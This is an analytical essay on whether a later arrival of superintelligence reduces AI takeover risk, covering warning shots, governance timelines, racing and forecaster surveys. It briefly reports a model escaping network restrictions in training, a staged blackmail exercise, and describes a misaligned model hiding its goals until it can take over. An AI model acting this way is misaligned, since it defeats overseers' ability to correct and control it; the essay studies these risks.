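If superintelligence arrives later, people will use imperfect models for more years, so there will be more opportunities for something to go visibly wrong. That is the simplest reason to expect more warning shots. Governments and the public would also have longer to hear about each one, argue over it and respond.

The weakness in this argument is that such warnings come only from models capable enough to cause a serious incident but too weak to take over. Extra years before models reach that range add no warnings. Suppose serious incidents happen about once a year, on average, while models are within it. The chance of at least one incident is then 39% if they pass through in six months and 98% if they take four years. So the number of warnings depends on how long models stay in that range, not on whether they enter it in 2027 or 2047.

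The time spent in this range may matter less if companies use their models on an enormous scale. During Mythos Preview's training, the model got around network restrictions to reach the internet in about 0.01% of episodes. At that rate, 300,000 episodes would include about 30 cases. If faults show up within days of a model's release, more months with the same model would reveal few new ones, and the number of warnings would depend mainly on how many levels of capability developers pass through. Extra time would still help people work out what the failures mean.

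Several warning shots happened in 2026, during a period of very fast progress. They count against Kokotajlo's view that if superintelligence arrived by 2035, it would probably come without any. Carlsmith expected some regardless of the date, and he will have been right if superintelligence does arrive by 2035, unless only disasters with many victims count as warning shots.

Kokotajlo also predicted that warnings would not help much, because people would patch the immediate problem and AI would become a partisan issue. Carlsmith thought that companies would have strong incentives to avoid costly failures. The response to the summer's incidents partly supports both views. Anthropic changed its security practices and planned an independent review by METR. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". But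 Anthropic continued to release more capable models, with Fable 5.1 coming out on 1 September, a month after the company reported the first incidents, and Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

Researchers can also produce warnings on purpose. A member of Anthropic's alignment team has said that the blackmail exercise was meant to be vivid enough to make the risk seem real to policymakers. Researchers can stage a failure like this without waiting years for an accident, but it may be less persuasive than a real one because critics can reply that the researchers arranged the situation to get the result.

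### The first system that could take over

Yudkowsky and Soares think trial and error will fail when it matters most. People can learn from a system that tries to take over and fails, but if one succeeds, they will not get to train a better version. Alignment therefore has to work on the first system capable of taking over, using only what researchers have learned from weaker ones.

These weaker systems may also be misleading. Suppose a model has goals that its developers didn't intend, and understands that they would retrain it if they found out. Behaving well serves those goals while the model is too weak to resist, but not once it can take over. Its behaviour could then change completely without any change in its goals, and no earlier test could have put it in quite the same position. A more capable system may also think of options that never occurred to its predecessors, so training against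 the old kinds of misconduct may not cover the new ones. In terms of the five steps, the worst failure might not appear while it is survivable, and fixes for earlier failures might not hold.

People who expect gradual change accept much of this. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, agreed that there is no second try after a successful takeover, but disputed that earlier failures can teach people nothing about alignment. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, some will be almost able to take over. They may misjudge their chances and get caught. How capable a system must be to take over also depends on the obstacles it faces, including computer security and other AI systems, so people could raise the required level.

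Developers already rely on change being gradual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that experience with earlier models makes severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment unlikely in newer ones. The report also lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which is roughly Yudkowsky and Soares's objection.

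Suppose, for illustration, that ten small increases in capability separate today's models from the first system that could take over, and that an alignment method has a 95% chance of still working after each one. If developers rush through all ten without checking, the method has a 60% chance of still working at the end. If they test and repair it after each of the first nine, only the last increase can leave it broken, and the chance rises to 95%.

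Now suppose that the last increase is different because the system can take over for the first time, and that the method has only a 50% chance of still working. Rushing then gives a 32% chance of success. Careful repair raises that to 50%, but even perfect repairs to the earlier systems can't raise it further. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the chance of the method working at the last increase far lower. If they are right, extra rounds with weaker systems would achieve very little, and extra years could reduce the risk only if people used them to find a method that they had good reason to trust before trying it.

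## The time companies and governments need to prepare

Even a reliable method for building an aligned superintelligence would help only if developers waited for it and then used it. Competition discourages both. Governments and companies could change this with tests, inspections and agreements, but they need time to set these up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a simple model from Carlsmith that shows what such institutions are for. The model compares the level of capability up to which a developer can build and use AI safely with the level the developer has reached. Safety research raises the first level, and ordinary AI research raises the second. The developer is safe while the first stays above the second. To keep it there, people must know roughly where both levels are and be able to stop when the second is about to overtake the first. Knowing the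 levels helps little if the developer can't stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much of safety research consists of measurement, such as tests for dangerous abilities and audits for hidden goals.

Testing requirements make companies look for problems they might prefer not to find, and can let a government block a model that fails. Outside evaluators can check whether a company's claims about safety are true. An agreement to slow down lets a company or country stop without letting a rival take the lead.

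Governments and outside evaluators both need time to prepare. Officials have to decide which tests count and how bad a result must be before they block a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that these risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Evaluators therefore have to work inside the company, and the two sides must first agree on what the evaluators may see and publish.

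Governments can arrange a slowdown quickly if the method is crude. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a temporary pause with almost no preparation, for instance by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A cap on the risk each company may take would be better, but it needs competent assessors who can withstand pressure from the companies. An international agreement also needs ways to catch a government that hides data centres. Without them, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips. An unprepared government could still stop AI development, but it would be less willing to try because it would have to give up more.

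### One law from proposal to enforcement

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He notes that AI models could hardly program four years ago and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. The European Union's AI Act, the first broad law on AI, took more than four years to get from proposal to enforcement.

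| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position, which adds duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the member states reach a political agreement |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of new general-purpose models |
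| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine these developers |
| August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models matter most for misalignment. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the severe risks. The European Commission got the power to enforce these duties five years and three months after it proposed the Act, but the original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators wrote most of those rules after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The wait was just over three years when counted from Parliament's position in June 2023.

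Another part of the Act covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and was due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Those dates are six years and seven months, and seven years and three months, after the Act was first proposed. These rules have less to do with misalignment, but the reason for the postponement is relevant: the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready more than a year after legislators had finished their part.

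If a government proposes a law on superintelligence in December 2026 and the law takes as long as the AI Act, officials could enforce it from March 2032. If it takes only as long as the rules for general-purpose models, they could enforce it from early 2030. Both dates are too late if superintelligence arrives in 2028. If it arrives in 2035, officials would have three to five years to enforce the law, see where it fails and amend it. For a law that takes as long as the Act to be enforceable by the start of 2028, a government would have had to propose it in the autumn of 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release.

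One law is weak evidence, and the AI Act is probably a slow case because it covers many uses of AI and needed the support of most of the EU's 27 countries. California moved faster. A state senator introduced a safety bill in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. A narrower law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, took effect in January 2026, a little under two years after the first bill was introduced. Even at that pace, a law proposed now would not take effect until late 2028. Governments can also use existing laws. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, the EU would have been enforcing its rules for general-purpose models for about two years, though it is unclear how effective those rules will be.

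### What happened in 2026

Voluntary measures moved much faster. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories, who later numbered 1,386, wrote that the world lacks these tools and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

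In September Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September. On 29 September both companies and four others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

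Anthropic kept its promise within about a month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Three weeks later the team published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

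OpenAI took nine weeks and offered less, naming four outside assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, with access limited in scope, looking for attempts by models to undermine their own or their successors' alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he thinks OpenAI chose good assessors and deserves some credit for acting without being forced to.

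On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In an explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called it very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

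On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will seek such an agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, that leaves about a year to turn a statement of principle into something countries can check.

### How much time these measures buy

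The AI Futures Project estimated how much Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI. Lifland reports a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because only the pretraining run stops. Researchers continue their other work, including the search for better methods, with help from the company's existing models.

Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. The table shows the median delays Lifland reports for a scenario in which companies follow the rule throughout takeoff, and estimates from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

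| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The two sets of figures agree partly because both come from the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff. Both fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. With Gan's safety yield, 12 extra months would lower the risk from 75% to about 40%, 126 days would lower it to about 62%, and three days would lower it by 0.3 percentage points.

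This is a little unfair to Anthropic, since the two to three days measure only how much later dangerous AI arrives, not whatever Anthropic achieves with the six weeks. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley notes that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If that makes the next model better aligned, the benefit could easily exceed that of a three-day delay.

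### Whether institutions respond to the date or to capability

People seem to act when AI alarms them, rather than after a certain number of years. Everything from the employees' letter to the training delay happened within five months, while AI was progressing very fast. The letter's signatories said they signed it because leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. Amodei wrote in November that everything is now happening faster. In Europe, too, lawmakers included general-purpose models in the AI Act more because of ChatGPT than because time had passed.

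If institutions prepare mainly after people become alarmed, the important period runs from the alarm to superintelligence. Suppose binding rules take four years from the alarm. If the alarm came in 2026, the rules would arrive in 2030, too late for superintelligence in 2028 and well before superintelligence in 2035. But if progress had stalled in 2025 and resumed only in 2033, the alarm would have been delayed too, and governments would be as unprepared for superintelligence in 2035 as they would have been in 2028 without the stall.

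That second history didn't happen. People are already alarmed, so extra years from now on would probably be useful, unless a long lull made everyone lose interest.

The earlier, calmer years also helped more than this argument suggests. Capability may determine when institutions act, but what they can do by then depends partly on how long people have been preparing. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before its staff began working inside the company, and Apollo Research had already tested OpenAI's training methods. If models like those of 2026 had appeared in 2020, companies would have had almost no experienced evaluators to bring in.

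The 2026 record can't properly separate the two influences, because AI became more capable as the years passed. But it does show a gap between voluntary and binding measures. Companies could give outsiders access within a month or two, and could restrict that access or redact the results just as quickly. Nobody produced an enforceable limit on the speed of development in those five months.

### What racing does to safety work

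Companies and countries that fear losing to a rival may hurry even when they know the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why this makes misalignment more likely. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI and use it for safety work before a stronger one replaces it. They then reach the next level of capability knowing less about safety than they would have without the race, and the gap grows with each level. Competition also gives developers a reason to move people and AI labour from safety to capabilities.

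People who favour racing often reply that alignment research depends on having capable models, so slower AI progress would only slow alignment too. The argument about halved time holds however useful each generation of AI is for safety research, because researchers still have half as long to work with it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that some preparation doesn't depend on better AI. Democracies need time to debate and pass laws, and the secrecy of a race makes it harder for the public to follow what companies are doing.

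Gan's paper on racing quantifies the mechanism using the same model of takeoff as before. In the model, three racing companies get through takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. If they kept racing but each raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance would fall only to 53.6%.

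In the model, three companies race for two main reasons. A catastrophe would destroy what all three have built, but each company counts only its own share of that loss. The company that reaches superintelligence first also has the best chance of winning a large commercial prize, which is the main reason they race. At racing speed, a company turns down another month of delay even though it would cut cumulative hazard by 0.083. Without the prize, it would accept a month's delay for a cut of only 0.0075.

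Gan assumed the racing speed and then set the level of competition to match it, so the model doesn't show that real companies race this hard. It also can't reproduce the assumed speed if the risk at full speed is below about 12%. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that one company's restraint will achieve much, since its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

Racing can also make an early arrival look more dangerous than its timing alone would make it. A race brings superintelligence sooner and makes developers more careless, so early arrivals would tend to involve careless developers. Those developers would still be careless if the same race took place in 2040 instead of 2028.

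Knowing about the danger may not be enough to end a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with invented payoffs for two countries. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, because racing adds risk. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think countries can avoid this outcome by influencing each other's choices, through cooperation or perhaps deterrence. They also note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, in which case racing might not be the better choice even if the rival is certain to race.

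### Why an agreement may get harder to keep

Some people want the US to slow down on its own first. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. A US slowdown without China would therefore give companies and governments at most about a year more to prepare. An international agreement could give them years or even decades.

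Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that it can backfire if one country slows down alone. If the country in second place keeps racing, a waiting period for new models lowers the risk from the leader's own AI but raises the risk for the world. The waiting period slows the leader mostly late in takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a very dangerous stage. This is an objection to Amodei's waiting period, unless China adopts something similar.

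Gan mainly studies a pause that both countries accept, in which each must be able to respond in time if the other secretly resumes work. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. But both countries keep adding chips, and by month 24 the follower has enough computing power to catch up in 5.7 months, although its AI is no better than before. The leader then has less time to react, so it needs more thorough monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's example, once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries, so they no longer have good reason to keep to it.

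| Conditions | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matching safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

The AI Futures Project's proposed agreement, Plan A, includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, which is nearly twice the longest period in the table. Gan's figures depend on assumed national interests and costs, so they can't show that Plan A would fail, but they are evidence of a problem its supporters have to solve.

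The same reasoning suggests that countries might find it harder to agree on a pause in 2040 than in 2028. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader by then, and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. Under the assumptions in Gan's basic example, that is too short for countries to agree to a pause, even on the first day. More companies might also be able to build the most advanced AI by 2040. Followers can train their models on a leader's outputs or steal the leader's model, which is usually easier than advancing the frontier. In Gan's model of racing companies, each company races harder as the number of companies grows, and total risk rises in the cases Gan calculated.

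Time could also make agreements easier. Engineers could develop cheaper ways to check what a data centre is doing, and in Gan's example halving the cost of monitoring adds about 13 months. Countries could agree to limit the supply of chips as well as their use, which would give them more time. It would also help if every company published its discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

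### Arrival in 2027, 2035 or 2045

In January 2026, Forethought described three possible dates for the full automation of AI research and development, after which it expects superintelligence.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely one of today's leading US companies | Probably the US, possibly China; perhaps a newer company or a government project | The US or China, about equally likely |
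| Use of AI by then | Fairly limited outside software | Governments and businesses have had about a decade to get used to it | AI has long been a deep part of the economy |
| Preparation | No major US government spending on safety research and no binding international agreement | Institutions better able to adopt new systems | The safety field has had about 20 more years to develop its understanding |

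The events of 2026 have not changed the first column much. The White House accord has no penalties, and Britain's proposed agreement has not been adopted.

Forethought judges AI takeover less likely on the longer timelines, partly because governments and philanthropists would have had more time to notice the danger and spend money on it. It gives no figure for how much less likely. Its published figures estimate how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible, with separate estimates from Mia and Will.

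| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Each figure is the product of four probabilities: that fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything, that no other great catastrophe happens, that enough people with good values have power, and that they don't then go wrong in working out or bargaining over what to do. For 2035, Mia's probabilities are 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, which multiply to 0.27. (Mia's probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, so the published 0.14 looks like a slip.)

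Both people think 2035 is the best of the three dates. The figures fall after that mainly because authoritarian governments, above all China's, gain influence. Mia puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage over every other country at 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates. But that risk has little to do with misalignment. Rule by a dictator whose AI obeyed every order would count as a bad outcome here, even though the developers had solved alignment. So someone who worries only about misalignment can't use these figures as a reason to prefer 2035 to 2045. Forethought also warns that the same two people might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

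A change in who leads AI development could still affect misalignment if the new leaders cared less about preventing it. Many safety researchers work at today's leading companies or collaborate with them. Forethought expects them to have less influence over a government project, and even less if China takes the lead. But it also thinks building a strong community of safety researchers in China would take a long time, and would be more useful if superintelligence arrives later. A later arrival might give China time to take the lead, but it could also give Chinese developers time to learn to build AI more safely.

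## What forecasters say about risk by date of arrival

Forethought thinks AI takeover is less likely if superintelligence arrives late, but doesn't say how much less. In September 2022, Eli Lifland asked readers of two online forums to estimate how the level of risk varies with the arrival date. He wrote in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022) that he knew of no earlier survey that had asked this.

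Readers estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five periods. The table shows the median estimates and those of five respondents.

| AGI arrives | Answers | Median | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Habryka | Quintin Pope | sbowman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 40 | 87% | 95% | 65% | 92% | 7% | 25% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 42 | 74.5% | 90% | 60% | 92% | 6% | 18% |
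| 2030 to 2040 | 43 | 65% | 75% | 55% | 89% | 5% | 15% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 41 | 46% | 50% | 50% | 87% | 4% | 35% |
| After 2060 | 42 | 34% | 50% | 45% | No answer | 4% | 45% |

Kokotajlo and one other person appear twice under slightly different names, because the two forums shared a single poll. Counting each once lowers the medians by at most three points.

The median falls by 28.5 points over the 22.5 years between the midpoints of the 2025–2030 and 2040–2060 periods, or about 1.3 points a year. That is close to the guess of one point a year in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, which came out the same year. The match only weakly supports either figure, since the people who produced them had probably read the same arguments.

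The answers are also four years old, so the 74.5% is a poor guide to what the same people would say today about an arrival in 2028. In 2022, when Lifland gave only a 9% chance that AGI would arrive before 2030, arrival in 2028 would have been a surprise and a sign that progress was much easier than most people thought. It would be less of a surprise now, and researchers know more about what kind of AI would probably arrive.

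### How one person's estimate changes with the date

Of the 31 people who answered all five questions, 30 gave a lower risk for an arrival after 2060 than for one between 2025 and 2030. The median drop was 45 points. Not everyone answered every question, so the medians for different periods come from different groups of people, but this is unlikely to be the only reason the medians fell.

Kokotajlo's answers fall steeply, from 95% to 50%. They are also higher than the estimate Kokotajlo gave Carlsmith in April 2021, which was about 50% if the relevant systems arrived by 2035. The two questions differ slightly, but Kokotajlo's estimate for roughly the same dates appears to have risen by at least 25 points in 17 months.

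Lifland's answers fall more gently, by five points from each period to the next. Pope's answers are low and those of the forum user Habryka are high, but both barely change between periods. Someone could give nearly flat answers like these and still believe that extra work helps, if they also think alignment is almost certainly easy or almost certainly out of reach.

Pope and Lifland give very different estimates of the danger, but they expect a later arrival to reduce it by about the same proportion. Lifland's estimate falls from 60% to 45%, which in Gan's terms removes 35% of the cumulative hazard, and Pope's falls from 6% to 4%, which removes 34%. Kokotajlo's falls from 90% to 50%, which removes 70%, so Kokotajlo expects the extra decades to achieve much more than the other two do.

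The exception among the 31 is sbowman, whose estimate falls from 25% to 15% for the 2030s and then climbs to 45% for an arrival after 2060. Another respondent, matthew.vandermerwe, skipped two of the periods but also gave rising estimates, from 28% for an arrival before 2025 to 63% for one after 2060. One could defend such a pattern by arguing that careless developers will take the lead later, or that later AI designs will be harder to align.

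Forecasters also disagreed widely about the risk for each period. For AGI arriving between 2025 and 2030, their answers ranged from 3% to 99%, with the middle half between 53% and 90%. For AGI arriving after 2060, the middle half of answers fell between 15% and 45%.

### Why Lifland's estimates fall only slowly

Lifland explained his own answers by dividing up the ways things could go well. He put the overall risk at about 50%, which left 50 points for success:

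- 10 points for worlds where alignment isn't very hard and common-sense safety efforts are enough
- 20 points for worlds where people solve it mainly through hard technical work, probably using weaker AIs to align stronger ones
- 20 points for worlds where the technical work also depends heavily on governments and companies slowing down, so that researchers have a long time with systems that are useful to study but not yet dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe

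He thought the date hardly mattered in worlds where alignment is easy. It mattered most where success depended on technical work, because a later arrival gives more time to do research and train researchers. Even there he was unsure, since on some assumptions a longer timeline means less time with strong systems. Where success depended on slowing down, he wasn't sure whether delay helped or hurt. By then, the leading companies or countries might not care about alignment at all, which would make coordination harder. He guessed that delay helped slightly, because longer timelines probably come with more warning shots.

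A careful forecaster can add to the separate arguments by judging their combined effect. Lifland concluded that the date matters "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

He also gave the chance of AGI arriving in each period: 1%, 8%, 28%, 25% and 38%. Weighting his conditional risks by these probabilities gives 50.45%, which matches his overall estimate. If he had become certain that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030 and kept the same conditional risks, his total would have risen by less than ten points, to 60%. Kokotajlo's conditional risks combined with Lifland's dates give a total of 61%, which the same certainty would raise to 90%. The same report of faster progress could therefore justify very different levels of alarm in the two forecasters, even if they believed it equally.

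None of these numbers exactly measures the chance of misalignment. A reader asked Lifland whether his figures implied that a misaligned AGI would always cause an existential catastrophe. He said no, because the first misaligned AGI might not be capable enough to cause one, especially on a weak definition of AGI. The post didn't define AGI, and another reader asked which definition he meant.

### Comparing people with different timelines

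The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, ran a more recent survey in February 2026. They asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median risk was 25% and the median year was 2033.

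People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates. The correlation between the expected year and the risk estimate was −0.25, which means that differences in the year were associated with about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With only 59 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to 0.01, so the data don't rule out that there is no relationship.

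Even a strong correlation would not show that these people think early arrival is more dangerous, because each of them gave a single risk estimate rather than one for each possible arrival date. For example, three people might expect AGI in 2028, 2033 and 2038 and put the risk at 50%, 30% and 10% respectively. The correlation between date and risk would be −1, but each person could still believe that the risk is the same whenever AGI arrives, and the first might just be more pessimistic than the third.

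Comparing different people's forecasts can also hide a relationship that each of them believes in. Suppose one person expects AGI in 2028 and another in 2038, and both put the risk at 30%. The first thinks the risk would be only 10% if AGI came in 2038, and the second thinks it would be 50% if AGI came in 2028. Their 30% estimates show no relationship between date and risk, though both believe a ten-year delay would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. Lifland's thread avoids this problem because he asked the same people about several dates.

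The 6% also does not mean that the date matters little. Half the attendees' dates fell between 2031 and 2036, while their risk estimates ran from 5% to 95%, so a few years' difference in dates could not explain much of the spread in risk. If everyone at the summit believed that risk falls by 1.3 points a year, as the 2022 medians suggest, and otherwise disagreed for unrelated reasons, the correlation would be roughly −0.2. The actual result is close to that, but it is also quite compatible with attendees not holding this belief.

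Worry and short timelines could go together for several other reasons. Someone who thinks AI progress is easy may expect both an early arrival and a fast takeoff. People who spend time with alarmed people may pick up both the worry and the short timelines from them. The estimates are also noisy because attendees understood the risk differently. One said most of their estimate came from dangers such as nuclear war, and others disagreed about whether disempowerment is bad if human values survive it.

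The survey's results also depend on who was invited. One critic guessed that the invitees' circle represents about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and the organisers accepted that they had selected for certain views. Another commenter named five other schools of thought, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee judged that about half of these were decently represented.

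This selection could have weakened the correlation. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 has little reason to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe unless they think one is quite likely, while someone who expects it in 2028 might do so even if they think the risk is modest. If so, the meeting would have had too few people with long timelines and low estimates of risk, whose answers would have strengthened the correlation.

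The attendees' views on spending differed more clearly. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing misaligned AI takeover, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards putting in fewer. That fits the idea that people with short timelines worry more about misalignment in particular, although people's views on where to add money also depend on how well funded a problem already seems.

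### Rapid and slow progress

The best recent estimates of risk by speed of AI progress come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of an expert panel in May and June 2026. The institute asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which over a tenth of humanity dies within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

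| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel both explained the gap by saying that faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach 10% of the population, and some expected warning events to lead to protective rules first.

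The panel's risk estimates are far lower than those in Lifland's thread, partly because the panel isn't made up of forum readers who already worry about AI, and partly because an AI takeover could happen without killing a tenth of humanity within five years.

The fivefold gap also reflects more than the date of arrival. A world with slow progress up to 2030 may get very capable AI in 2045, in 2090 or not at all, so the 2% combines the risk from a late arrival with the chance of no arrival. If all the danger came from AI at the rapid scenario's level, and the experts thought a slow world had only a one-in-five chance of reaching that level by 2100, the risk given arrival would be 10% in both worlds and the date would make no difference. One in five seems low after the progress of 2026, so some of the gap probably reflects a belief that a later arrival is safer. Some of it may also arise because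 the rapid world has 70 years of such AI before 2100 in which something could go wrong, including misuse by people.

When the experts made no assumption about speed, they put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Averaging their estimates for rapid and slow progress, with a 25% chance of rapid and a 75% chance of slow, gives roughly the same numbers. This is only a rough guide, because medians don't combine like averages and progress could also be moderate. If the chance of rapid progress were 75%, the risk by 2050 would be about 4%, even if the experts' estimates for each speed stayed the same.

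That adjustment may be needed. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. These errors were about speed, so they don't show that the same people are wrong about the risk at a given speed.

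Other forecasts assume that AGI arrives but don't vary the date. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed the arrival of AGI or something similarly transformative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 142 forecasters together gave a 2% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI (will_aldred, 2024). A figure like that can't support or contradict the claim about early arrival unless the same forecasters estimate the risk for different arrival dates, such as 2028 and 2045. Forecasters also can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, because they wouldn't survive it.

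### Paul Christiano's warning

The most widely reported warning of late 2026 came from Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. He hoped the true chance was lower because governments might step in.

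The 50% figure is the chance of takeover within three years, not the chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives in that time. It could mean that superintelligence is almost certain to arrive by then and about 50% likely to take over, or that it has a 60% chance of arriving and an 83% chance of taking over if it does. Christiano gave no matching figure for superintelligence in 2040, so his estimate doesn't show whether he thinks a later arrival would be safer.

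A week later, in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down. These estimates can't be divided to get a 30% risk of takeover conditional on superintelligence arriving within the year, because the first allows for the possibility that developers slow down and the second assumes that they don't.

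He also said that at full speed the risk over the year would be significantly more than 10%. This estimate shares an assumption with the one-in-three chance, so dividing it by that chance gives a risk of more than 30% if superintelligence arrives within a year. The calculation works only if nothing short of superintelligence could take over, and there is still no estimate for a later arrival to compare it with.

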